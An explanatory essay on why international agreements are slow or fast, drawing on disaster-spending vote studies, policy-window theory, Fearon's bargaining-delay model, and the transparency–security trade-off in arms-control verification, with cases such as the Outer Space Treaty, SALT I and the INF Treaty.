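A simple comparison of counties would mislead, because places that flood often may differ politically from places that do not. The study therefore estimated an equation of this form:

*vote share = county effect + year effect + b₁ × damage + b₂ × relief + b₃ × preparedness + b₄ × previous vote share*

The county effect controls for whatever stays the same about a county, and the year effect controls for national conditions that year, such as an unpopular president or a strong economy. The estimates therefore come from changes in spending within a county, compared with changes elsewhere at the same election. Spending is measured as the natural logarithm of one plus dollars per person, so that a few huge payments do not dominate the result.

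The coefficient on relief was 0.454, with a standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty) of 0.133. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party would gain 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points. By this estimate, one extra vote costs about $27,000 in relief. The coefficient on preparedness was −0.136, with a standard error of 0.104, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

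Even so, a 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so an extra $6.7 million of spending saved about $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar. That figure covers only one four-year cycle. Flood defences last longer, but they wear out, and later savings are worth less today. With 4 per cent interest and 6 per cent depreciation a year, the saving shrinks by about a third every cycle, and the total value of a dollar spent comes to about $15.

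This is an average return, as the study points out. If governments build the most useful defences first, the next dollar would save less than $15. But the gap between $15 and $1 is large enough that the United States was very probably spending too little on preparedness. Preparedness spending also fell relative to relief, from 28 cents per dollar of relief in the 1988 cycle to 5 cents in the 2004 cycle. Without grants to fire departments, many of them related to terrorism, the 2004 figure is 1 cent.

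The data do not fit well with the usual explanation for all this, which is that voters have short memories. Relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief spread over three years. Voters ignored both large and small preparedness projects, even those that began and ended within one presidential term, for which the president could plausibly claim the credit. They rewarded money paid directly to people, but relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, won no detectable votes. Direct payments made up only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending, too little to show whether voters would have rewarded more of them.

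The causation may partly run the other way, because counties received 1.8 per cent more relief for each additional percentage point they had given the president's party at the previous election. The study controls for that earlier vote, which should remove much of the problem, but the control may not account for a party sending money where it expects to gain support. Gasper and Reeves (2011) separately studied elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006. They found that voters punished leaders for severe weather damage but reacted much more strongly to what the leaders did about it, which also suggests that voters reward visible action.

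A treaty is even less likely to win votes than a flood wall, because it pays nobody directly and voters cannot see the harm it prevents. But the evidence concerns one country's voters and domestic spending, so it can only suggest how leaders think about treaties. It also can't explain every fast response. The officials who extended the swap lines did not face election, and neither did China's rulers, whose diplomats voted for Resolution 1373. Votes help explain why elected leaders care so much about emergencies, but the speed of the response depends more on who has to agree.

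Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, partly contradicts the pattern. The federal government provided more than $94.8 billion in relief, but the president's party lost heavily in the next two national elections. Healy and Malhotra suggest that coverage of the bungled first days had already fixed voters' opinion of the administration. Katrina also made prevention popular for a while. In 2006, 64 per cent of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, although experts had been warning about the state's levees before the hurricane. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and flood walls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern.

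### Policy windows

In a 1984 book, the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why issues rise and fall like this, drawing on 247 interviews with officials, lobbyists and others who worked on American health and transport policy. He concluded that three things develop largely independently of one another. People come to see a condition as a problem, often after a disaster or a striking statistic. Specialists work on proposals, sometimes for years before anyone in power is interested. And politics changes with elections, public mood and the strength of organised groups.

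A major change becomes likely when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide, which Kingdon called a policy window. These windows are short because people lose interest, officials change jobs, or a first measure makes people think the problem is solved. Somebody also has to connect the proposal to the problem before the window closes. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs and found that they often had a favourite solution long before the problem that made it attractive.

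Resolution 1373 fits this account closely. The attacks made terrorist finance urgent, the 1999 treaty supplied much of the text, and in September 2001 no government wanted to oppose the United States on the subject. In Syria, the Chemical Weapons Convention provided the solution, and Russia's proposal gave Obama a way to avoid a vote he might lose. Resolution 2532 was delayed because one condition was missing. Nobody doubted the problem, and a short text on a ceasefire was easy to write, but poor relations between Washington and Beijing kept the Council from adopting it sooner.

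Kingdon's account is less useful for prediction. An analyst who sees a new law can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and some helpful politics behind it, and can explain the absence of a law by saying that one of the three was missing. This resembles the circular use of political will as an explanation. The account becomes testable only if someone checks in advance whether a proposal exists and whether the governments with a veto would accept it. Kingdon also based it on US domestic politics, where a majority in Congress and a president's signature are enough. For a treaty, the political conditions have to be right in many capitals at about the same time and remain so until enough states have ratified.

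### Disasters without a precedent

A policy window often opens because of a disaster, which is little help against a danger that might destroy a whole society the first time it occurs. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, calls the neglect of such dangers the "tragedy of the uncommons", after the "tragedy of the commons", in which people who share a resource each have an incentive to use too much of it.

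Wiener developed the idea in a review of two books about catastrophe and collapse (*Book Reviews*, 2005). Communities often manage to protect shared forests, fisheries or air because warnings, such as scarcer fish or rising prices, let people change the rules before the resource is gone. A large asteroid impact or an attack with an engineered disease might come without such gradual warnings, so institutions that normally learn from mistakes would have nothing to learn from until it was too late.

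The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a later lecture by Wiener, names three causes of neglect. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can remember an example, so they overlook an event nobody has experienced. Wiener calls this the unavailability heuristic. People also suffer from mass numbing, meaning their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of possible victims. The third cause is underdeterrence. The threat of a lawsuit or prison sentence restrains people only if courts survive to carry it out, and a large enough catastrophe might leave none.

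According to Wiener, the public usually worries more than experts about familiar dangers, but less about dangers of this sort. He bases the case for early action on the impossibility of learning from experience, as well as on uncertainty. Governments can safely try out many things they are uncertain about and correct them later, but some mistakes would leave them no chance to do so.

Experts who do worry may keep quiet. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, in which people hesitated to warn about unlikely but very large risks. They expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasting society's resources if nothing happened. The pattern appeared in American and Chinese samples and among local policymakers, legal experts and AI researchers.

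Even expert warnings may fail. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2022) models a group whose members all contribute to a shared harm and are advised by an expert who cares only about the welfare of the whole group. The members cannot check the advice. If the group is large or the damage is not very severe, they learn nothing from the expert and act on their existing beliefs. The likely reason is that each member bears only part of the harm it causes, so the expert wants it to cut back further than it would choose to and has a motive to exaggerate. A government that receives a scientific report on a global danger could discount it for the same reason, but unlike the members in the model, it can also commission its own scientists.

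There is also evidence against the general claim that rare risks are neglected. Wiener's review cites research by Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others which finds that people sometimes ignore routine risks and overestimate rare ones that they dread. Nuclear accidents are a likely example. People may pay close attention to a danger they can picture even if it has never happened, so rarity alone does not predict whether a government will act. Early action can also be a mistake. In one of Wiener's examples, an attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into several pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth.

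### Treaties before any disaster

Governments sometimes act to prevent a danger, as they did with the Outer Space Treaty. It bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit and the Moon, and military bases from the Moon and other celestial bodies. No country had stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit when states agreed to the treaty, and none is known to have done so since.

The treaty was also quick. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted drafts in June 1966, and the UN General Assembly approved the agreed text on 19 December. The treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967, the US Senate consented in April by 88 votes to 0, and it entered into force on 10 October. The talks took about six months, and the treaty entered into force about ten months after they ended. All eight agreements in the earlier table took longer to negotiate, although New START, which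 involved only two countries, took just a few months more.

As with New START, states had done much of the work earlier. In October 1963 the General Assembly called on all states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, after both superpowers said they had no intention of putting them there. That December it adopted a declaration of legal principles for space, many of which the Outer Space Treaty repeats. The treaty took a little over three years to adopt, counting from the 1963 resolutions.

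Prevention in space also followed two events in 1962. In July the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, which damaged several satellites and put out street lights in Hawaii, well over a thousand kilometres away. The Cuban Missile Crisis followed in October. Johnson writes that the major powers acted to control nuclear arms only after that crisis had shown them how close they were to war. The crisis may therefore have encouraged prevention in space, even though nobody had suffered an attack from orbit.

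The more important reason for the speed is that the superpowers gave up little by accepting the ban. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times, and it is harder to maintain and control than a missile on the ground. The treaty did not affect ballistic missiles, which travel through space on their way to a target, and both superpowers kept thousands of them. The Soviet Union even continued testing a weapon that would enter orbit and come down before completing a full circle. In November 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that these tests did not violate the treaty.

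Several other preventive treaties are similar. In 1959 twelve states agreed to ban military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica, which had little military use for any of them. A 1995 protocol banned laser weapons designed to blind people, which no army was then known to have used in battle. According to Johnson, the Soviet Union and the United States pushed through the Biological Weapons Convention after they recognised that germ weapons were of no practical use to them.

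The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a harder case, because the ability to build nuclear weapons is very valuable. It too aimed to prevent a danger that had not yet fully appeared. But the United States and the Soviet Union, which wrote most of it, gave up very little. The treaty imposes strict inspections on states without nuclear weapons and none on the five that had them, and Johnson describes it as designed to protect the interests of the two superpowers. Like Resolution 1373, it placed most of the burden on states other than those that led the work. Unlike the resolution, it allowed states to refuse to join, as India did.

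These treaties also weaken Wiener's explanation, at least for weapons. Few voters in 1966 were demanding rules for the Moon, but that did not matter much because a small number of officials could make the treaty without them. Public indifference seems more likely to block prevention that is expensive or requires a country to give up something it relies on. A stronger test of foresight would be a treaty in which a great power gave up a weapon central to its defence before that weapon had done any harm, and none of the treaties above did that.

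## Why do states delay a deal that would benefit them all?

States can delay a treaty for years even when every version under discussion would benefit them all, because each holds out for the version it prefers. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modeled such delays mathematically and found, unexpectedly, that states may take longer to agree the more they care about the future.

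Earlier theorists had mostly treated arms control as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. If the two sides expect to deal with each other for a long time, each can deter the other from cheating by threatening to stop cooperating in return. The threat works better when states give a lot of weight to future gains and losses, a condition called a long shadow of the future. On this view, patient states that can monitor each other should cooperate fairly easily. Fearon objected that a treaty can nearly always take many forms, and states have to agree on one before anyone can keep or break it.

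### Holding out

Suppose two states could gain a total of 1 unit a year by cooperating. Fearon allows only two deals, which give state 1 a yearly share of either x or y and state 2 the rest. Since x is larger than y, state 1 prefers the first deal and state 2 prefers the second. If x = 0.7 and y = 0.3, they are arguing over who gets 0.7 and who gets 0.3.

Until one state gives in, neither gains anything, and each bears a cost of no agreement, written c1 for state 1 and c2 for state 2. This is what a state loses in each year without a deal, such as the money it spends on an arms race. The discount rate, r, measures how quickly a gain loses value the further away it is. At r = 0.1 a year, a gain one year away counts for about 10 per cent less than the same gain today. When r is low, states give more weight to future gains, which is known as a long shadow of the future.

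In this example, each state loses 0.1 for every year without a deal. If state 2 gives in, state 1 gains an extra 0.4 a year indefinitely, which is worth 0.4/0.1 = 4 today at a discount rate of 10 per cent. By waiting one more year, state 1 loses about 0.4, which is the 0.3 it could have had from the worse deal plus the 0.1 from having no deal. Waiting therefore breaks even if state 2 has a 10 per cent chance of giving in that year. State 1 would wait if the chance were higher and give in now if it were lower. A stand-off can last only if both states are at this break-even point, so each gives in at a rate of 10 per cent a year. The combined rate is 20 per cent a year, so the average wait is five years.

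Fearon's general formula for the expected delay t, if the states do not settle at once, is:

*t = (x − y) / (r[1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)])*

The table applies it to the same two deals, with equal costs for both states.

| Yearly cost of no agreement to each state | Average delay, r = 0.1 | Chance of a deal within a year, r = 0.1 | Average delay, r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0 years | 18% | 10.0 years |
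| 0.5 | 2.5 years | 33% | 5.0 years |
| 1 | 1.5 years | 48% | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.9 years | 68% | 1.7 years |

Halving the discount rate doubles the delay, because patient states value decades of the better deal more and mind the wait less. A wider gap between the two deals also lengthens the delay.

An emergency usually raises c1 and c2. After Lehman Brothers collapsed, each day without dollars brought more banks closer to default, so a long argument about the terms of a swap line would have hurt both the Federal Reserve and its partners. An emergency also often shortens the period for which the terms will matter. Suppose c1 and c2 stay at 0.1 but the need to cooperate disappears after one year. Getting the better deal is then worth a little under 0.4 instead of 4, and the average delay falls from five years to about four months.

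The formula includes only the losses of the governments that have to agree, which can be much smaller than the harm to everyone else. COVID-19 was a global disaster in the spring of 2020, but a Security Council appeal for ceasefires would have done little to reduce the losses of the United States or China. That is probably why the two governments could spend months arguing over whether to mention the WHO.

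In the model, short-sighted politicians have a high r, which shortens the delay. This fits awkwardly with the common complaint that treaties are slow because politicians think only about the next election. The two ideas can both be true if short-sightedness slows treaties in other ways. A leader whom nobody blames for a distant danger sees little to lose from having no agreement this year, which means a low c and a longer wait. And if both governments are short-sighted, each may doubt that the other would keep a deal, and then neither has a reason to start talks.

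### Will the deal hold?

Once the states have chosen a deal, each has to decide whether to keep it. Write z for state 1's yearly share under the deal, so that state 2 gets 1 − z. A state that cheats while the other complies gets a per year, where a is greater than 1. (The cheated state loses b per year, but b does not affect the result.) The cheat enjoys this gain only for the detection lag, Δ, which is the time the other side needs to notice and respond. Fearon assumes that both then stop cooperating for good and go back to paying c1 and c2. Neither state will cheat if

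*rΔ ≤ the smaller of ln[(a + c1)/(a − z)] and ln[(a + c2)/(a − (1 − z))]*

where ln is the natural logarithm. The two expressions are the limits for state 1 and state 2, and the smaller one decides because either state can wreck the deal.

Suppose cheating pays 2 a year, with r and both costs still at 0.1. The state with the 0.3 share is more tempted to cheat, and it will comply only if the other side can catch it and respond within about 2.1 years. An equal split would raise that limit to 3.4 years, because neither state would have such a small share. If cheating paid 10 a year, as a secret weapons programme conceivably might, the limit for the unequal deal would fall to about five months. Inspection is one way to shorten the lag between cheating and response.

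When states give more weight to future benefits, they are more likely to keep to a deal, but they also bargain for longer over its terms. They have a reason to hold out for the deal they prefer only if both possible deals would last. If neither would, they have no reason to argue seriously about terms, and if only one would, they have no choice to make. Better ways of detecting cheating could therefore make a treaty possible but also start a long argument about its terms.

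The higher losses in an emergency encourage states to comply with a deal as well as to reach one quickly. With losses of 2 each, the state with the smaller share would keep the deal even if cheating took up to 8.6 years to detect, because going back to no agreement would hurt it so much. But this holds only while the losses stay high. If states sign during a scare and the danger then seems to pass, the deal becomes harder to enforce on the state with the smaller share.

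### Hidden costs

If each state knows how much the other loses by waiting, delay is not inevitable. One of them may give in at the start, and the formula describes only what happens if neither does. Delay is harder to avoid when these losses are secret. A government that badly needs a treaty has as much reason to say it can do without one as a government that really can. Holding out is more convincing than saying so because the state that holds out also suffers from the delay.

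Fearon's example gives the winner the whole benefit (x = 1 and y = 0). Each state knows its own cost of no agreement, c, and knows only that the other's lies somewhere between 1 and 2, with every value equally likely. He shows that the states can then hold out for a time of

*t(c) = (1/r) ln[c / (2(c − 1))]*

With r = 0.1, a state with a cost of 2 gives in immediately, one with a cost of 1.5 waits four years, and one with a cost of 1.1 waits 17 years. The state with the lower cost therefore gets the deal it wants, but the states learn which one that is only through a delay that harms both.

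Fearon gives the average delay as (ln 8 − 1)/r, which would be almost eleven years here. This appears to be a mistake, because the formula gives the average time at which the more stubborn state would have given in, and the dispute ends as soon as the other state gives in. The strategy in his model implies an average of (1 − ln 2)/r, or about three years. The main result still holds, since both expressions double when r falls by half.

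The version with secret costs also corrects an odd feature of the simpler one. When costs are known, each state's rate of giving in depends on the other's cost. With the 0.7 and 0.3 deals and delay costs of 2 for state 1 and 0.1 for state 2, state 2 would give in nearly six times as fast, although state 1 suffers far more from the delay. The simpler version is therefore a poor guide to who wins, though it may be a fair guide to how long a stand-off lasts.

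### Arms and trade talks

Fearon then examined real negotiations, mainly between the United States and the Soviet Union and on world trade. He called this a preliminary assessment, not a full test.

In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote in a memo that the "Soviet Bloc economy cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He argued that this gave the United States bargaining power, which it should not give up for little in return. Fearon considers the memo a clear case of holding out, in which Dulles accepted the cost of an arms race because he expected the Soviet Union to back down first.

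The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had read the same period differently, concluding that most American officials preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could conceivably have reached with the Soviet Union. If he is right, there was no deal that both sides wanted, so there is no delay to explain. The memo doesn't settle the question, because an official who wanted no agreement might have written the same thing.

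SALT I is a clearer example. By then each superpower could count the other's missile launchers by satellite, which removed much of the worry about cheating, but the talks still took two and a half years. Fearon finds that the main obstacles were how many missile defences each side could have, where it could put them, and which missiles to count.

Trade negotiators also waited for each other. The Kennedy Round of world trade talks reached its main compromises in May 1967, shortly before the American president's authority to negotiate expired. John W. Evans, whose history of the round Fearon quotes, thought the two were connected. The Americans did not want to compromise until they were sure nobody would offer more, and the others hoped the Americans would give way to save the talks. That hope faded only when the US administration did not ask Congress for more time.

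A similar deadline failed two rounds later, in the Uruguay Round. The president's authority expired in December 1990, just after the talks had broken down over farm subsidies. Congress extended it to June 1993, but the parties did not finish until December 1993. The law had allowed for an extension, so the first deadline was probably less convincing than the one in 1967.

Other studies of completed talks also seldom find that fear of cheating was the main difficulty. Fearon warns against reading too much into this, because governments that expect a treaty to be unenforceable may never negotiate seriously. Anyone who studies only serious negotiations will therefore mostly see arguments about terms.

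He also compared subjects by how long states expect an agreement to last. States quickly agree to intervene together in currency markets, where the task may be over within weeks. Border disputes can last for generations, as Russia and Japan's dispute over the Kuril Islands has, even though both countries lose trade and investment because of it. This fits the model, but territory differs from currency intervention in many other ways. For example, politicians can rarely give up land without being accused of betrayal.

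### Agreements with an end date

Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, tested Fearon's idea on a random sample of international agreements from several issue areas. They could not observe how much each government cared about the future, so they used how long the agreement was meant to last instead. They compared agreements with a fixed end date, or short-term for some other reason, with agreements that had no end date. If Fearon was right, open-ended agreements should have taken longer to negotiate.

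Talks on agreements without an end date took twice as long as talks on agreements with one. Bearce and colleagues conclude that an end date can shorten talks but may make the agreement less durable.

A random sample is much better evidence than cases chosen to illustrate a theory. The eight agreements in the earlier table lean the same way, although they are too few to prove anything. The five without an end date took a median of 3.2 years to negotiate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, with its initial term of 25 years, took 2.8 years, and New START, with its ten-year life, took 0.9. (SALT I produced one agreement of each kind.)

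But states choose their end dates, so the sample cannot show how much faster a particular set of talks would have gone with one. States may put end dates on modest agreements that would have been easy to negotiate anyway, which would make end dates seem to speed up talks more than they do. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the existing legal and institutional setting strongly affects whether states choose an end date. New START, for example, had an end date, but its negotiators could also build on START.

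The comparison could also understate the effect of an end date if states often use one when agreement is already hard to reach. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that states use end dates partly as insurance against events they cannot foresee. That uncertainty might also make an agreement harder to negotiate. Negotiators may also add an end date to rescue talks that are already slow. The non-nuclear states won their 25-year term in the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after long bargaining.

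Bearce and colleagues' sample, like Simonelli's, leaves out failed talks. If talks on open-ended agreements fail more often, the comparison again understates the difference. The result is therefore good evidence that long-lasting agreements take longer to negotiate, but weaker evidence that adding an end date would halve the time.

### Too simple?

Fearon's model allows only two possible deals, which he calls probably its most restrictive assumption. Real negotiators can usually split the difference. In the standard bargaining model, two fully informed sides take turns making any offer they like, and they typically agree at once, however patient they are. Fearon replies that governments may have to win over ministries and interest groups before they can make a new offer, so in practice they make few. Sometimes there are only two options. When Singapore and Australia negotiated a trade agreement,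 Singapore wanted to list the services it would open to competition, while Australia wanted every service open except those on a list. Singapore gave way after long talks.

Later work shows that states can also delay when they have more than two options. Fernandez and Glazer, in *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents*, modelled wage talks in which a union can strike while the two sides exchange offers. The two sides can go through several rounds of strikes before they settle, even though both are rational and neither has private information. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, found that states with private information can reach a peaceful agreement after a series of offers and counteroffers, as long as the dissatisfied state is not too impatient.

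These models make delay plausible, but they don't show that more patience always means more delay. Fearon accepts that bargaining theory has no clear answer once states can make any offer they like. In the special case where one side makes all the offers, only the other has private information, and both know that a deal would benefit them, agreement becomes almost immediate as the two sides grow more patient. Few arms talks meet these conditions, since both sides usually make offers and have private information.

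One test also casts doubt on the gap between the two deals, x − y, as a cause of delay. *Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich, 2016) studied 198 negotiations over trade agreements since 1990. It measured how far apart countries started by comparing the agreements each had signed before. A larger difference did not make the talks longer, but it did make countries less likely to open talks at all. The countries that were furthest apart may therefore be missing from the data on length. The measure is also rough, because two treaty texts can differ a lot on points that neither government cares about.

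Lechner and Wüthrich also found evidence against treating a state as a single decision-maker. Democracies finished trade talks faster than autocracies, perhaps because their leaders wanted a success before the next election. But this advantage weakened as agreements required more new commitments. Once these covered about 19 per cent or more of a country's usual terms, democratic leaders became reluctant to agree. They were especially cautious about services, investment, intellectual property and product standards. An arms control treaty that opens factories to foreign inspectors for the first time is arguably more like these ambitious agreements than like a routine tariff cut.

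An election can also change who is negotiating. *Reelection and Renegotiation* (2018) models talks in which one government may lose office before the talks end, and any agreement it makes becomes the starting point for its successor. Depending on what the voters and the other government want, this can help the two sides agree or cause the talks to fail. Fearon could represent the risk of losing office as a higher r, but that would leave out who comes next.

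He also assumes that costs stay the same however long the talks last, whereas real governments sometimes delay in order to change them. Dong (2025) argues in *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiations* that states often stall while they build up arms or look for allies, hoping to bargain from a stronger position later. The other side can't always tell whether a delay is deliberate or unavoidable. If it waits, it may face a stronger opponent, but if it attacks, it may start a war over an unintended delay.

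## Why does checking compliance slow arms control?

A government that cannot tell why its rival is stalling may also be unable to tell whether the rival is keeping the treaty once both have signed. Suppose two countries agree to scrap all their missiles and one secretly keeps 200. The honest country has no missiles left to respond with. If both had agreed to keep 1,000, the 200 hidden missiles would have mattered much less. How much a state will give up depends on how well it can check the other side, so negotiators have to settle the limits and the verification together.

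Fearon's model takes the detection lag as given. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states don't shorten it. A state can prove its compliance by letting foreign inspectors go anywhere. If inspectors would catch any violation at once, the other side would risk nothing by signing, however hostile or dishonest the first state was. But an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Inspections that reveal enough to detect cheating may therefore also help an attacker. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

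### When a deal is still possible

In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. The first state will keep a deal only if

*δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k*

The right side is the temptation to cheat. A period of secret work costs k and has a probability λ of producing the new weapon, which would leave the cheating state better off by G than if it were punished. The left side is what the cheating state could lose. S is the total that a deal saves the two states, so it is the most the watching state can offer as a reward. The cheating state loses the reward if the work succeeds, because the weapon then becomes known, or if the work fails but the watching state notices it, which has a probability τ. The factor δ discounts the next period.

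In an example with invented numbers, two states share benefits worth 20 in total, and δ = 0.95. In a conflict, the watching state would get 12 and the other state 6, so a deal saves 2. With the new weapon, the other state would get 14, a gain of 8. If λ = 0.1 and k = 0.05, the deal holds as long as the chance of detection is at least 30 per cent per period. If λ doubles because the other state has better engineers, that chance must be at least 72 per cent.

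If satellites and spies give a high enough chance of detecting cheating, the states need no inspections. Otherwise the second state must allow them, and they must not strengthen the inspecting state so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. In this example, the inspecting state's expected result in a conflict can rise from 12 to at most about 13.25. The table assumes that intelligence alone gives a 10 per cent chance of detection, and that whatever the inspecting state gains in a conflict, the other loses.

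| Military gain to the inspecting state from each extra 10 points of detection | Detection needed | Highest detection that is still safe | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.3 | 34% | 52% | Yes |
| 0.6 | 41% | 31% | No |

In the last row, no terms would work, so the states are not holding out for better ones, as they were in Fearon's model. Waiting helps only if someone finds a less revealing way to inspect or if the stakes change, as they could in a crisis. If each state stood to lose one more unit in a conflict, and inspections gave away nothing, the detection needed would fall from 30 per cent to about 12. Frightened governments may therefore be able to accept weaker checks.

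Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be mildest where few other secrets lie near the weapon. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They also think deals are easier between open societies, which can watch each other without inspections. They think it also helps if a neutral body does the inspecting and reports only whether a state is complying, but both sides must believe that the body is neutral and that nobody has planted spies in it.

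### Iraq, battleships and the INF Treaty

The United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, and the CIA reportedly used them to contact people plotting against Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspections, mostly at Saddam's palaces and at the Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work and the office was responsible for concealing it, but Saddam also lived in the palaces and the office protected him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

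Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. Their claim about inspections is plausible, because recordings of Saddam's meetings show his officials worrying about this danger. It is harder to accept that inspections would have prevented the war. Full inspections might not have satisfied the United States, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended and the United States was already trying to overthrow Saddam.

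Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new one without inspections. Air forces were harder to check because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. The Allies had inspected Germany's forces closely in the 1920s and thought the inspections worked. But Britain refused to be inspected itself, partly because inspections would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and France might then stop believing its promises of protection.

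The INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, shows how the difficulty of checking compliance can delay a treaty and how negotiators can overcome it. The missiles were carried on mobile launchers that were hard to track by satellite. The Soviet Union also built the banned SS-20 in the same factory as the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, and the two missiles had identical first stages.

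The United States at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States, where they could look at stealth technology and radar. An appendix by Coe and Vaynman describes how the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratories in late 1983 for ways to monitor a factory's gates. Sandia began working on specific designs in 1986, which led to an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage of a missile inside its canister. The scanner could identify an SS-20 without revealing much about an SS-25.

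Soviet leaders also changed their minds. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the disorder in Soviet divisions. The politicians overruled him because they had decided that the army was protecting its reputation more than the country. In November 1987, less than a month before the treaty was finished, the two sides had agreed on the missiles but were still arguing about which sites to inspect.

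This is good evidence that verification delayed the final stage, but weaker evidence about the years before, because the first round of talks faced another obstacle. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, when new American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe.

Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This shows how important the cases are, but it is not an estimate of how much spending better inspections would have prevented.

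### Weapons that look like something else

Warships are easy to tell from merchant ships, but a laboratory that makes vaccines may look just like one that makes germ weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sorts 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armies and businesses use them. It counts 29 cases because some technologies changed category over time. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close inspection reveals more when the technology is widely used.

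| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites. States reached agreements with few problems over checking. | Warships, aircraft, artillery. States relied on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear and chemical technology. States often accepted close inspection. | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970. States reached almost no agreements. |

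Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it. Space technology moved there from the opposite corner. The Outer Space Treaty had no provisions for verifying its ban on orbiting nuclear weapons, because American officials were confident that they could spot one themselves. Leaving out verification probably helped the superpowers agree quickly, as did how little they gave up. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Three sets of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections close enough to verify a ban could reveal too much.

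The pattern is striking, but sorting the technologies involves judgement, and Vaynman and Volpe knew how each case had turned out. They count chemical technology as having few uses because armies gave chemical weapons a narrow role. They describe the military role of biological weapons as narrow too, yet they put modern biotechnology among the technologies with many uses. Chemistry and biotechnology both have large civilian industries. If chemistry also belongs in the dead zone, the Chemical Weapons Convention is a large exception to the theory.

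### SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers on both sides, with inspectors to check. The Soviet Union refused the inspectors, and the proposal failed. American officials had privately concluded that inspections of missile factories were against their own interests too, but that they could not check a freeze without them. SALT I, which the two countries signed in 1972, avoided inspections by limiting only what each side could count from a distance.

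By the time the SALT talks opened in 1969, the United States was willing to rely on satellites to check compliance. Satellites could reliably detect silos and submarines but not the missiles inside, so the negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles. That left SALT I without a limit on how many warheads a missile could carry, and over the next decade both sides added thousands.

Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the difference between 1964 and 1972. Vaynman and Volpe instead credit changes in the missiles. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme and its nuclear forces. It later put its missiles in underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed on open pads, and by 1971 American intelligence could easily tell the two apart. Vaynman co-wrote both accounts, which are compatible because better satellite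 images help more when missiles and space rockets look different.

A simpler explanation is also possible. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union far behind in numbers, which was reason enough to reject it with or without inspectors. By 1972 it had largely caught up. Satellites did not make the SALT talks quick because, as Fearon found, the two sides still had to agree on the terms.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

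States negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention much faster than the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because they left verification out of the biological treaty. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused or an ally may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty, joined it, and then secretly built an enormous germ weapons programme, which Russia admitted in 1992.

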